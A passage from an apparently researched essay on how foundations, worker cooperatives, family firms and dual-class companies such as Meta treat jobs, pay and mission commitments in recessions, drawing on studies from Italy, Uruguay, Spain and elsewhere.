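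In 2024 Mozilla cut mission work as well as product staff. In February the company laid off about 60 people, mostly in product development. In November the foundation cut about 30 per cent of its staff, which TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work* estimates at around 36 people. Quinn reports in *Mozilla Foundation Axes Staff, Halting Advocacy Efforts* that the foundation's executive director told staff that advocacy and global programmes, two of its main activities, were "no longer a part of our structure". A spokesperson then told Engadget (2024) that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the foundation's work and that the foundation was rethinking its approach.

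The email to staff is better evidence because it describes what happened to the jobs. Mozilla could resume advocacy in another form, but in the meantime it paid fewer people to do that work, and those who remained no longer had their own department. Like the hospital services that were easy to cut, advocacy has distant benefits that go mostly to people who aren't customers.

Money was probably part of the reason the Mozilla Foundation laid off staff and closed its advocacy unit in 2024, but it did not say so. It cited agility, impact and a "relentless onslaught of change". A few months earlier, a court case over Google's monopoly had put the future of Firefox in doubt, according to It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down* (2024), and the judge had yet to decide on a remedy. If that was the cause, the foundation gave up part of its mission in anticipation of a fall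 in revenue.

### What the cases share

All three controllers kept their votes, and none of the companies needed an outside investor to rescue it, so no controller had to give up power to keep a promise. All three accepted job cuts. Novo Nordisk's foundation publicly backed them, Bosch's trust left the company's management in place to make them, and Mozilla's chair announced them herself. These decisions contrast with Danish research that found better job retention at foundation-owned companies. They are less surprising because none of the three structures was set up mainly to protect employment. Their purposes concern medical research, a company's independence and an open internet.

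Commitments to outsiders held up better where someone had set money aside for them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could raise its grants in a bad year because it had a large portfolio outside the company, much as cash helped the Californian non-profit hospitals protect their patients. The foundation could also have used its reserves to argue for slower redundancies, but it pressed for faster change.

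These three cases show that foundations can act like this, but not how often they do. Thousands of companies are owned by foundations, and these three are famous ones whose troubles made the news. A foundation that quietly kept its staff through a bad year would be much harder to find. The cases also lack a comparison group. Shareholders in an ordinary drug company might have replaced the chief executive sooner than Novo Nordisk's foundation did and cut more jobs, or they might have been content with profits that had barely fallen.

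## Cooperatives in recessions: wages, jobs and survival

Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Mozilla all cut jobs under controllers with a mission, and in each case someone other than the workforce had the final say. In a worker cooperative, the people whose jobs are at risk elect the board, so its record in a recession shows how workers share losses when they control the decision.

### Why members cut their own pay

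Suppose a cooperative has 100 members who each earn €30,000 a year, so their pay comes to €3 million. A slump reduces the money left after all other costs from €3 million to €2.4 million, and there is now only enough work for 80 people. The members have at least three options:

| Response | Pay per member | Members still employed | Taken from reserves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut jobs | €30,000 | 80 | 0 |
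| Cut pay by a fifth | €24,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Cut pay by a tenth and run a loss | €27,000 | 100 | €300,000 |

A member who has no idea who would have to leave faces a one-in-five chance of losing €30,000 under the job cuts, and a certain loss of €6,000 under the larger pay cut. The average loss is the same, so anyone who dislikes risk will vote for the pay cut. Unemployment benefit weakens this preference because it replaces part of a lost salary. Knowing who would go weakens it much more, so the vote protects jobs most reliably when all members face the same risk. If the slump affects only one workshop of 20 people, the other 80 can outvote them and keep their full pay.

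An ordinary company could also offer to cut pay instead of jobs, but its staff have less reason to accept. Alves, Burdin and Dean (2016), in *Workplace democracy and job flows*, point out that managers know more than workers about the company's finances and may exaggerate its troubles. A promise to restore pay later is also hard to enforce. Members who control the firm can demand to see the accounts and vote to restore their pay.

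Early theory predicted something stranger. In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward modelled a cooperative whose members want the highest possible income each, which is

y = [p × Q(L) − F] / L,

where p is the price of the product, L the number of members, Q(L) their output and F a fixed cost such as rent. The cooperative adds members until the revenue from one more, p × Q′(L), equals the income y that each member already receives. Substituting this into the formula gives

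p × [Q(L) − L × Q′(L)] = F.

If each extra member adds less output than the one before, the part in square brackets grows with L, so L must rise when the price falls to keep the two sides equal. Ward's cooperative therefore takes on members in a slump, to spread the rent over more people, and sheds them in a boom.

Studies of real cooperatives have not confirmed this, according to *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013). They have repeatedly found that employment changes less in cooperatives than in other firms when demand rises or falls. One reason is that real members, unlike those in Ward's model, are reluctant to vote to expel one another because they might be chosen themselves.

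### Pay, jobs and reserves in Italy

Much of the evidence comes from Italy, which had 17,857 worker cooperatives in 2021. They employed about 442,000 people, or 3 per cent of private-sector workers, according to Benveniste's *Buying Out the Means of Production* (2025). The United States has a few hundred, with fewer than 7,000 workers in total.

Cristini, Grasseni and Signori (2023), in *Can worker cooperatives stabilize employment and remain financially sound*, used the accounts of every Italian worker cooperative from 2011 to 2018, a period of prolonged recession, and compared the cooperatives with a control group of ordinary firms. When demand fell, the cooperatives lost fewer jobs than the control group, but their wages, profitability and equity ratio fell further.

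This matches the last row of the table. The members gave up some pay, but not enough to cover the full cost of keeping everyone on, so the firm became weaker. If the invented cooperative has €1.2 million of equity and loses €300,000 a year, it would use up that equity in four years. Italy's slump and its aftermath lasted longer than that. A cooperative that survives has less money for the next recession, and its members have both their jobs and their savings in a weaker firm.

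Part of the cushion comes from Italian law, which requires cooperatives to put at least 30 per cent of their profits into reserves that members can never divide among themselves (Benveniste 2026, a newer version of the same paper). Like the ban on distributing profits in a non-profit, the rule forces the firm to save in good years. Many cooperatives need this help to save, because members close to retirement gain little from money that stays in the firm. Outside capital is also hard to find. Lenders may fear that members will vote themselves high wages and leave the debts unpaid, and investors who do provide money may want control in return, as happened at Britain's Co-operative Bank.

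Members who had accepted lower wages to get through the slump could not count on better ones in the recovery, although in theory they accept less in bad years in exchange for more in good ones. When demand rose in construction and in services that need little specialist knowledge, which together account for more than 70 per cent of the cooperatives, employment grew by more than in the control group but wages did not. Cristini and colleagues conclude that most cooperatives chose growth at the expense of their members' pay.

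The same pattern appears in earlier decades, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one recession. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) followed Italian firms and their workers from 1982 to 1994. Wages were more volatile in cooperatives than in ordinary firms, and employment was less volatile. Cooperative wages were also 14 per cent lower on average, which would cost a member €4,200 a year if the going rate were €30,000. Workers may accept part of that gap in return for a secure job. Cooperatives may also attract people who have worse prospects elsewhere or care less about money.

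Cooperatives have found it harder to provide job security since the pandemic. *Splitting the Pie in Italian Cooperatives* (2025), a University of Bologna study, compared about 9,000 cooperatives of all types with about 150,000 other firms between 2014 and 2023. It reports that employment at the cooperatives grew faster until 2018 and held up better in 2020, the only year in which the other firms lost jobs. From 2021 to 2023, employment grew much more slowly at the cooperatives than at the other firms.

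A thin margin may be part of the reason. Labour's share of value added (revenue minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) stayed at about 84 or 85 per cent in the cooperatives throughout the decade, while in the other firms it fell from 67 to 63 per cent. By the end of the decade, a cooperative had about €15 of every €100 of value added left for interest, tax, new equipment and savings, compared with €37 in another firm. Some of this gap exists because cooperatives are more common in labour-intensive industries. The study covers only firms that traded throughout the ten years, so it is open to survivorship bias.

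### Crises in Uruguay and Spain

Uruguay's crisis was much deeper. Its economy shrank by an average of 3.7 per cent a year between 1999 and 2002, and unemployment reached 17 per cent. A 2009 study by Burdín and Dean found that, as in Italy, cooperatives there had steadier employment and more variable pay than ordinary firms.

Alves and colleagues later used monthly social security records from 1996 to 2009 to measure job creation and job destruction separately. In a typical month, ordinary firms created jobs equal to about 4 per cent of their existing ones and destroyed nearly as many. Cooperatives created and destroyed jobs at less than half those rates. During the crisis, ordinary firms destroyed more jobs than they created for four consecutive years, while cooperatives did so only in 2002, and only slightly.

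That comparison makes the existing cooperatives look better than they were, because they also lost jobs on balance, though more slowly than ordinary firms. New cooperatives, including some that workers formed out of failing companies, made up for those losses. A cooperative sector can therefore keep growing in a crisis while its established members shrink.

The Spanish evidence is mixed. *Employment in cooperative societies* compared employment cycles from 1995 to 2014 and found no significant evidence that cooperatives were a refuge in bad times. After the crisis, employment in cooperatives became more sensitive to the state of the economy. *Cooperative employment cycles in Spain. Does regional localization matter?* (Sala-Ríos, Farré-Perdiguer and Torres-Solé, 2020) found some resilience, but it varied by region. The cooperatives that survived the 2008 crisis were mostly small and mature,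 with sound financial ratios but negative profit margins, as one would expect of firms that use their reserves to preserve jobs.

### Do cooperatives fail more often?

A smaller share of new worker-managed firms than of ordinary firms closed in Uruguay, although cooperatives should fail more often if their members keep too many people on and let their reserves run down. Burdín used social security records from January 1997 to July 2009 to follow every new firm from its first month, including those that failed early, in each industry with at least one cooperative. By the end, 90 of the 223 worker-managed firms (40 per cent) had closed, compared with 53 per cent of the nearly 29,000 ordinary firms.

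These raw figures aren't a fair comparison. Uruguayan law required a cooperative to have at least six members, while about 85 per cent of ordinary firms started with fewer than six workers, and very small firms often fail. Cooperatives also paid less payroll tax. Burdín therefore estimated the hazard of closure, which is the chance that a firm closes in a given month if it is still open at the start of it. In the main model, the hazard at age t is

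h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × Coop + β₂ × controls),

where h₀(t) is the underlying risk at that age, Coop is 1 for a cooperative and 0 for any other firm, and the controls include starting size, starting wages, industry and year of founding. The method makes no assumption about how the underlying risk changes as a firm gets older. In these data it peaked at around two years. The method does assume that being a cooperative multiplies the risk by the same factor, exp(β₁), at every age. Burdín also fitted models without that assumption and again found that cooperatives lasted longer.

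After the study excluded the smallest firms and adjusted for tax, cooperatives' risk of closing at any given time was 29 per cent lower than that of ordinary firms. If ordinary firms had a constant 1 per cent risk of closing each month, about 55 per cent would still be open after five years, compared with about 65 per cent of cooperatives, whose monthly risk would be 0.71 per cent.

The difference may come mainly from services. In an estimate that included the smallest firms, cooperatives in services had a 46 per cent lower hazard than ordinary firms, while those in manufacturing and transport showed no significant difference. Service firms need little equipment, so a cooperative's difficulty in raising capital matters less in services.

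Members might also keep a hopeless firm open because they have nowhere else to go. If that explained their survival, cooperatives' survival advantage should be greatest when jobs are scarce. Burdín compared the recession of 1999–2002 with the boom of 2004–2007 and found an advantage in both, slightly larger in the boom. The recession estimate was only weakly significant, so the study is better evidence about ordinary years than about crises.

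Steady employment seems to explain part of the advantage. When Burdín adjusted for how much each firm's workforce fluctuated, the advantage shrank by about a third. Adjusting for fluctuations in pay made no difference. Because a firm may shed staff when it is about to close, Burdín also used employment fluctuations before 2004 to predict later closures, with similar results. This fits the theory of long-term bargains, in which secure workers invest more in their firm. But the people who start cooperatives may also be unusually committed, and adjusting for size or industry can't rule that out.

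### When workers buy the firm

Italian workers sometimes take over an employer that is close to collapse. Under a 1985 law, they can form a cooperative and buy the company's assets with their unemployment benefits, severance pay and savings. A state agency can lend them up to twice what they put in. Researchers can use these buyouts to observe the same business before and after its workers took control.

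Benveniste matched 26 buyouts with 92 companies that had been similar in size, earnings, hiring and broad sector three years earlier. These companies also went through a restructuring in the same year, but kept ordinary owners. The method is again difference-in-differences. The newer version of the study gives these changes, relative to the comparison companies:

| Outcome after the buyout | Estimated difference |
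|---|---|
| Average weekly base pay | About 9 per cent lower |
| Pay near the top (90th percentile) | 12.7 per cent lower |
| Pay in the middle | 5.5 per cent lower |
| Pay near the bottom (10th percentile) | 3.5 per cent lower |
| Employment in the following year | About 36 per cent lower |
| Employment from two years after the buyout | No detectable difference |

The highest earners gave up the most, as one might expect where everyone has one vote and most voters earn less than the average. Pay changes were similar among people who stayed throughout, so the changes were not simply the result of well-paid staff leaving. The buyouts were also more likely to have no managers.

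Members may receive a share of the profits on top of their base pay. With the largest plausible share included, their total pay was 2.4 per cent higher than in the comparison companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members had therefore exchanged part of a fixed wage for a payment that depends on profit, and in a year without profit they bear the whole 9 per cent cut.

The early fall in employment complicates the claim that buyouts save jobs. Benveniste thinks most of the workers who left chose to, because joining meant risking their unemployment benefits on a firm that had just failed. A large association of cooperatives also told Benveniste that these firms very rarely lay off ordinary staff. Both points are plausible, but the records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, and Benveniste acknowledges in the 2025 version of the study that competition and lenders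 may have pushed some buyouts to exclude some workers. Employment later recovered because the firms hired heavily, but this didn't necessarily help the workers who had left.

The comparison may also make the buyouts look worse than they were. Every comparison company had an owner willing to restart it. The buyouts' finances were deteriorating faster, which suggests that some had no such investor and would otherwise have closed. Where closure was the alternative, keeping nearly two-thirds of the jobs was a large gain. In the 2025 version, workers who joined a buyout were 12.8 percentage points more likely than those in the comparison companies to have a job two years later, at the same firm or elsewhere.

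Benveniste found that the buyouts had somewhat higher survival rates, by 5 percentage points after three years, 9 after four and 1.5 after five. With 26 buyouts, a single closure changes the rate by almost 4 points, so the comparison adds little to Burdín's evidence.

### Members and hired workers

Most cooperatives also employ non-members, who work beside the members but have no vote, even on their own dismissal. How a cooperative treats them is a good test of how far its mission extends. To get their tax advantages, Uruguayan cooperatives could have no more than one permanent hired worker for every five members.

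Alves and colleagues found that members' jobs in those cooperatives were very stable, while hired workers' jobs appeared and disappeared faster than jobs in ordinary firms. Burdín and Dean had found earlier that the total number of hired workers changed little when prices rose or fell. These findings are compatible because a cooperative that replaces two of its 20 hired workers each month always has 20, even though none of them has a secure job.

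The members may have used hired staff as a buffer to protect themselves. The hired staff may also have done seasonal work, which would have been unstable under any owner, but the records don't include occupations. Whatever the reason, the protected share of the workforce tended to shrink as cooperatives aged, because hired staff became more numerous relative to members. Some hired staff could expect to become members, since about a fifth of members had started as employees.

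In Spain, employment of hired workers fell less at cooperatives than at ordinary firms when unemployment rose. *Employment and Wages over the Business Cycle in Worker-Owned Firms* (Garcia-Louzao, 2019) compares only hired employees in the two kinds of firm, using social security records for 2005 to 2016 from about 7,000 cooperative workplaces and 458,000 ordinary ones. Each extra percentage point of national unemployment went with a 1.4 per cent fall in employment at an ordinary workplace and a 0.4 per cent fall at a cooperative. Hired workers at cooperatives didn't take larger cuts in wages or hours in return, as both changed by similar amounts in the two groups.

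The raw totals show a smaller advantage. Between 2008 and 2013, employment fell by about 20 per cent in the ordinary firms and 16 per cent in the cooperatives. The cooperatives did much better when the housing bubble burst, losing 6 per cent of their jobs by 2010 while ordinary firms lost 13 per cent. In the debt crisis that followed, they did worse, losing 9 per cent while ordinary firms lost 6 per cent. Having few construction firms helped the cooperatives at first, but their estimated advantage was larger when construction was left out. It was smaller when the estimate allowed for each industry's own fluctuations.

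If hired staff didn't bear the cost of the stability in Spain, the members most likely did. Garcia-Louzao had to leave members out, because many register as self-employed and the records don't link them to their cooperatives. Spanish labour law and collective agreements also restrict pay cuts for employees, which may explain why hired workers' wages moved the same way everywhere. The contrast with Uruguay suggests that hired workers' treatment depends on national rules and the type of work as well as on the members' goodwill.

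### Fagor

The case of Fagor Electrodomésticos, a maker of fridges, cookers and washing machines, showed that solidarity within the Mondragon group had limits. Fagor grew out of the group's first cooperative, founded in 1956, and expanded abroad by buying the French appliance maker Brandt in 2005. Spain's housing crash then removed much of the demand for new kitchens. Fagor's members accepted lower pay, and the other Mondragon cooperatives gave it financial support.

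The other Mondragon cooperatives had covered Fagor's losses for years, but when it asked for more money in October 2013, the group refused. Mondragon's leaders said that Fagor's plan no longer met the needs of the market and that the money would not secure the company's future. The other cooperatives had good reason to stop lending, because each further loan put their own members' jobs and savings at risk. Fagor entered insolvency proceedings the next month, with about 5,600 employees worldwide.

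Fagor's members lost the capital they had put into the firm, but the Mondragon group tried to find them work. Many moved to its other cooperatives, sometimes temporarily, and others retired early with help from its mutual insurance fund. Hired staff, including workers at foreign subsidiaries such as Brandt, were not members and had no equivalent claim. Their prospects depended on public support and on whether a buyer wanted their factory.

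Members benefited from control even when their cooperative failed, but their commitment was to one another, and they used votes, reserves and transfers within the group to honour it. Studies of cooperatives in recessions measure pay, jobs and survival, which all matter to the people who vote. A cooperative that cut product testing to avoid a larger pay cut would do just as well on these measures as one that kept testing. Customers and neighbours have even less influence over that decision than hired workers do, so steady jobs for members are no reason to expect a staff-run firm to keep an expensive promise to the public.

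## Family control and dual-class shares in downturns

A family that controls a company usually has much of its wealth in that one firm, as the members of a cooperative often do. Unlike them, it can decide what to cut without anyone else's vote. It could use that power to keep staff and projects through a slump, or to protect its own position at everyone else's expense. Researchers have found evidence of both in the 2008 crisis, partly because they defined family firms differently and measured different things.

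### Less investment and lower returns in 2008

Lins, Volpin and Wagner (2013), in *Does Family Control Matter?*, compared 8,584 listed non-bank companies in 35 countries, excluding the United States. They counted a company as family-controlled if a family held at least 25 per cent of the votes at the end of 2006, directly or through other companies. Families controlled 11 per cent of the sample. Another 25 per cent had other large owners, such as a parent company or a state. The remaining 64 per cent were widely held, meaning that no owner had a quarter of the votes.

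Between August 2008 and March 2009, the median company's shares lost 41 per cent. After adjusting for size, debt, industry, country and other features, Lins and colleagues found that family firms' shares returned 1.7 percentage points less than those of widely held firms and 4 points less than those of firms with another kind of large owner. The 1.7-point gap is small next to the 41 per cent loss, but it remained in many alternative tests.

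The families' decisions are more informative than the share prices. Lins and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 2008 and 2009 with the two years before. Family firms cut spending on buildings and equipment by 0.52 per cent of assets more than other firms did, which is about a seventh of the 3.7 per cent that a typical company spent. The two groups did not differ in borrowing, cash holdings, dividends or share issues, so if the families had access to cheaper money, they did not use it.

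Companies that cut investment more also lost more value, and Lins and colleagues attribute about a third of the family firms' extra losses to these cuts. That share is uncertain because a company losing customers would have invested less and lost value whoever owned it.

Lins and colleagues also looked at families that controlled several listed companies. When one of these companies was among the worst-hit 5 or 10 per cent of the whole sample, the family's healthier companies cut investment by 4 to 21 per cent more than companies in family groups without a company in that worst-hit group. They conclude that families tried to save their other companies at the expense of the healthy firms' outside shareholders. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 15 or 29 healthy companies, depending on the cut-off, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when "worst-hit" is defined more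 loosely. Moving money from strong firms to weak ones isn't necessarily selfish either. The Mondragon cooperatives did much the same for Fagor, and Fagor's workers benefited.

If the families made the cuts to help their companies survive, it is unclear whether the cuts worked. Only 74 of the companies had disappeared from the stock market by the end of 2009, and family control made no difference to the odds. That is too few failures, over too short a period, to be conclusive.

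The lower returns were concentrated in family firms that had plenty of cash or cash flow, or less transparent accounts. Other family firms did no worse than widely held ones. Financial buffers helped hospitals protect their patients, but here they made investors more suspicious of families, presumably because a family can spend a reserve on whatever it wants. This is evidence about what investors feared, and the study didn't observe families taking the money.

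### Studies that found family firms more resilient

The largest study on the other side, *The Resilient Family Firm* by van Essen, Strike and colleagues, compared 2,949 listed companies in 27 European countries. It counted a family as the controller if the family was the largest owner and held at least 5 per cent of the votes. Family firms in the sample had better share returns in the crisis, though this result was only weakly significant, and were less likely to cut jobs or wages.

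These advantages are much smaller than the main coefficients suggest. The regression allows the effect of family control to vary with a country's laws, so the estimated advantage in returns is

0.168 − 0.021 × I − 0.052 × E − 0.080 × R,

where I measures the protection of investors, E the protection of employees and R the rule of law. The coefficient of 0.168 is therefore the advantage in a country that scores zero on all three, which describes nowhere in the sample. With the average scores of 0.47, 0.56 and 1.43, the advantage is 0.168 − 0.010 − 0.029 − 0.114 = 0.015, less than a tenth of the headline figure.

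The same calculation for jobs implies that in a given year of the crisis a family firm was about 7 percentage points less likely than other firms to shrink its workforce by more than 1 per cent, compared with about 20 points before the crisis. These figures are rough because several of the coefficients are imprecise, but they suggest that family firms protected jobs in ordinary years and that much of this protection disappeared in the crisis. Van Essen and colleagues note that the advantage for employees existed before the crisis as well.

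Italian evidence favours family firms more clearly. *Weathering the storm* (Minichilli, Brogi and Calabrò, 2016) covers all listed industrial companies in Italy from 2002 to 2012 and finds that family-controlled ones were consistently more profitable during the crisis. Firms with a family member as chief executive and ownership spread among several relatives did best. The paper suggests that families care about status and influence in good years but concentrate on financial results once the firm's survival is in doubt. This is consistent with the finding that Spanish families accepted a greater risk of failure to keep their olive oil mills, if those families changed course when failure came close.

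*Family Ownership During the Covid-19 Pandemic*, by Amore, Quarato and Pelucco, found that Italian listed firms with a controlling family again did better than others in the pandemic, especially if a family member was also chief executive. Gresse's 2025 literature review, *Are family firms more resilient than non-family firms in times of crises?*, adds that the advantage appeared mainly in labour-intensive industries. It also covers Bauweraerts's study of unlisted Belgian firms and a study of large American firms by Zhou and colleagues. Both found that family firms were more profitable than others in the years around 2009, but in the American study the advantage belonged to firms whose founder was still involved.

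Some owners also risk money they hold outside the company to give it a financial buffer. The Martin Hilti Family Trust is the sole shareholder of Hilti, a maker of construction tools. Gresse reports that in 2020 the trust gave up its dividend and arranged a standby credit of 200 million Swiss francs for the company. Staff at headquarters voluntarily gave up 5 per cent of their pay in exchange for days off, and the savings went into a hardship fund for employees worldwide.

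### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Companies | What made a firm a family firm | Family firms in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lins and colleagues | 8,584 listed, 35 countries, 2008–2009 | 25 per cent of votes | Lower share returns, less investment, similar layoffs |
| van Essen and colleagues | 2,949 listed, 27 European countries, 2007–2009 | Largest owner, with at least 5 per cent of votes | Slightly higher share returns, fewer job and wage cuts |
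| Minichilli and colleagues | 219 listed, Italy, 2002–2012 | 25 per cent of ownership | Higher profits |
| Bauweraerts | 219 unlisted, Belgium, 2002–2011 | Two of: half the shares, family management, most board seats | Higher profits |
| Zhou and colleagues | 394 large listed, United States, 2006–2010 | A founder or heir in a senior role, or a large family stake | Higher profits where the founder was involved |
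| Amore and colleagues | 356 listed, Italy, 2020 | 25 per cent of shares | Higher share returns and profits |

Most of the favourable results concern profits, while the unfavourable one concerns share prices. Cutting investment can make profitability look better for a few years. Suppose two firms each have assets of 100 and earn 8 a year, and each could borrow 10 to build a plant that would earn nothing for two years and 2 a year after that. The firm that builds the plant reports a return on assets of 7.3 per cent (8 on 110) for two years. The firm that cancels it reports 8 per cent and appears more resilient. If investors believe in the plant, they will value the firm that builds it more highly from the day construction starts.

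Zhou and colleagues found that founder-led firms invested less and made fewer acquisitions during the crisis. They call this prudence, because managers under pressure tend to gamble on projects that lift short-term earnings. Lins and colleagues found a similar cut in investment but call it a cost to outside shareholders. Both may be right about some firms. But the American data end in 2010, before most of the cancelled projects could have paid off, so they can't show whether founders rejected bad projects or good ones. A company that skimped on maintenance or product testing would also look prudent over two years.

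The measure of performance can't explain everything, since van Essen and colleagues and Amore and colleagues also used share returns. The kind of crisis may matter. In 2008 banks cut lending, whereas in 2020 sales collapsed but governments and central banks kept credit flowing. A family that fears losing control to a lender or a new investor has more to worry about when credit is scarce. Even then, some families had an advantage. According to *Family Control and the Cost of Debt*, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the interest margin on large bank loans rose by at least 0.24 percentage points less for founding-family firms than for others, which would save at least $1.2 million a year on a $500 million loan.

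Definitions also matter, because a threshold of 25 per cent of the votes measures a family's power but not whether anyone in the family uses it. The founder or a relative ran many of the firms that did well. Gresse makes this point and two others that I find less convincing. Gresse says that Lins and colleagues compared firms with each other and did not follow them over time, but a share return is itself a change over time, and their analysis of investment followed each firm for four years. Gresse also says that every study found deeper investment cuts at family firms, but Gresse's own summary of the Italian pandemic study reports no significant difference in investment.

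Differences in the comparison group may be the most neglected explanation for the conflicting results. In the Italian pandemic sample, 236 of the 356 companies were family firms. The other 120 are a small and probably unusual group, because families control most listed companies in Italy. In the international sample, nearly two-thirds of companies were widely held. Family firms might therefore look resilient in the Italian sample and fragile in the international one even if they behaved the same way in both.

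### Heirs who keep their staff on

Family firms might deliver lower returns in a slump because they are keeping promises to employees. *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms* (Sraer and Thesmar, 2007) provides the best evidence for such promises. It studied companies on the French stock market between 1994 and 2000. About two-thirds were family firms, and many had a descendant of the founder as chief executive.

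The 2006 working-paper version relates each company's employment to sales in the rest of its industry. When those sales fell by 10 per cent, employment at heir-run companies fell by about 2.7 percentage points less than at comparable widely held ones. Founder-run companies showed a smaller effect that could be due to chance, and family firms with an outside chief executive showed none. Heir-run companies also paid workers of similar skill, age and seniority about 4 to 5 per cent less than widely held companies did.

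Sraer and Thesmar interpret this as a long-term bargain in which employees accept lower pay for a safer job. Foundations are supposed to make such bargains possible. Members of Italian cooperatives make a similar trade, but they vote for it themselves.

Steadier sales are another explanation besides the bargain. Sales at heir-run companies were less sensitive to the industry's ups and downs, by almost as much as employment was, and a company with steady orders has less reason to dismiss people. Heirs might have inherited firms in sheltered markets, but Sraer and Thesmar found, using a crude measure of competition, that heir-run firms were more common in competitive industries than widely held firms were.

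France had no deep crisis in those years, just a weak patch before 1997 and then a boom. Lins and colleagues looked for the same kind of protection in 2008 and 2009 and found that family firms were as likely as others to lay off staff and reduce labour costs. The two findings are compatible if families insure their employees against ordinary fluctuations but not against a collapse. The fall in the European gap from about 20 points to 7 points suggests the same thing. Such insurance is still valuable to employees, even though it is weakest in a collapse, when they need it most.

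### Dual-class shares

A family with 25 per cent of the votes may still need allies to win a vote, but a founder with super-voting shares often does not, so dual-class companies are a better comparison for a mission controller whom nobody can outvote. Very few studies directly test how these companies behave in a downturn, and I know of none that measures safety.

*The Control Risk Premium* (Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to testing how investors see such companies in bad times. It covers 2,379 American industrial companies from 2001 to 2015. Founding families controlled 89 per cent of those with dual-class shares, holding on average 58 per cent of the votes and 31 per cent of the capital. These companies traded at a discount of about 12 per cent, but their shares returned about 3.5 percentage points a year more than those of comparable companies. The extra return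 was larger when the economy was uncertain.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that investors regard family control as a risk and demand higher returns for bearing it. If so, investors worry about it most when the economy is shaky. The study doesn't show what the families did to cause this concern, and the shares of dual-class family firms were actually less volatile than those of other family firms. The risk would therefore have to lie in rare extreme outcomes, which Anderson and colleagues do find more likely at dual-class companies. Alternatively, investors may dislike unequal votes and underprice the shares, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

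Dual-class companies also borrowed more, with debt averaging 25 per cent of assets, compared with 19 per cent at companies with equal votes. The gap was wider among family firms, at 25 and 16 per cent. Borrowing lets a family raise money without giving up votes, but it leaves the company less of a buffer in a slump. Foundation-owned companies borrowed less than their peers. Extra votes may therefore leave a company more exposed to lenders, even as they protect it from investors.

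Few dual-class companies have a controller with a public purpose. One is the chocolate maker Hershey, which Milton Hershey left to a trust that supports a school. The trust has 76 per cent of the votes. Dual-class companies without a controlling family make up about 1 per cent of the observations in the study, and many of those are dual-class for technical reasons, so they can't be used to test how a charitable controller behaves in a crisis.

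### Benefits that fade with age

Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, give a reason to expect founders' use of their votes to change over time. In their model, a founder works harder to build a company if shareholders can't dismiss her once the work is done. But a founder whom nobody can dismiss gradually takes more for herself. The share of the company's cash flow that she diverts after t years is

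b = φ × (1 − e^(−τt)),

where φ is the most she will ever take and τ is how quickly she becomes entrenched. If φ is 20 per cent and τ is 0.1, she diverts about 4 per cent after two years and 17 per cent after twenty. The diversion need not be theft. It includes projects that lose money for shareholders but please the founder.

The August 2026 version of the paper tests this with data on American companies from 1971 to 2022. About 230 companies switched from equal votes to dual-class shares. Compared with similar companies that didn't switch, their Tobin's q rose by 0.21 in the year of the change. This advantage lasted about five years, then shrank, and had essentially gone after ten. Their patenting, a rough measure of the founder's effort, remained higher throughout. Investors seem to have expected something like this. When companies no older than 12 years announced a switch, their shares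 rose by 2.9 per cent on average. For older companies the reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower, which made it slightly negative.

The companies that switched to dual-class shares and their comparison group had similar trends beforehand, which supports the idea that the extra votes caused the change. However, a founder who privately expects a run of inventions has a reason to secure her votes before outsiders notice, and earlier trends would not reveal that.

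The finding closest to a downturn test concerns companies with weak sales growth. Among these, investment responded less to the quality of opportunities at mature dual-class companies than at companies whose shares carry equal votes. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that entrenched founders are reluctant to abandon what they have built. That reluctance hurts shareholders, but a founder who kept paying for expensive safety tests through a slump would produce the same pattern, because that spending wouldn't respond to the prospect of profit either. The data therefore can't be used to distinguish commitment to a mission from attachment to a personal project.

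Some critics want the extra votes to expire after a fixed period, under a "sunset provision". Kim and colleagues warn that this could weaken founders' incentives from the start, though their evidence is indirect. When companies gave up their dual-class shares, value fell at first in those without a sunset provision and did not change noticeably in those with one. A sunset also poses a problem for safety commitments, because the founder loses the power to defend a commitment along with the power to break it.

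### Meta in 2022

In 2022 annual revenue at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, fell for the first time, by roughly 1 per cent to about $117 billion. Its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value over the year, and Kim and colleagues note that investors blamed the dual-class structure. Mark Zuckerberg had staked the company's future on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. The division building it lost $13.7 billion in 2022, up from $10.2 billion in 2021.

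In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner, whose fund held Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut its staff costs by a fifth and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg accepted much of the first request but ignored the second. In November Meta cut more than 11,000 jobs, about 13 per cent of its workforce, and Zuckerberg named the metaverse among the priorities that would continue. Another 10,000 job cuts followed in March 2023, and that year Meta's metaverse division lost about $16 billion.

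Meta had enough money in 2022 for its controller to keep the staff, the metaverse or both. It made an operating profit of about $29 billion and spent about $28 billion buying back its own shares, twice what the metaverse division lost. The share price recovered strongly in 2023, which many investors credited to the job cuts, but the recovery is weak evidence of whether the metaverse spending was wise.

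At Meta, safety and responsibility work had less protection than the metaverse. In September 2022 the company disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people whose job was to anticipate harm from new products. It said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in Meta. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. By then revenue was growing by more than a fifth a year, so a shortage of money can't explain that decision.

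An ordinary company might have done the same to those teams. Microsoft, whose shares carry one vote each, dismissed its ethics and society team during the layoffs of early 2023. But an ordinary company would have found it much harder to keep losing more than $13 billion a year on a project that its investors wanted to shrink. Zuckerberg cared about the project, and his votes let him keep funding it. The same votes could have kept the Responsible Innovation team, which even at $500,000 a person would have cost about $12 million a year, less than a thousandth of the metaverse division's loss.

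## When new capital comes with a change of control: the Co-operative Bank and OpenAI

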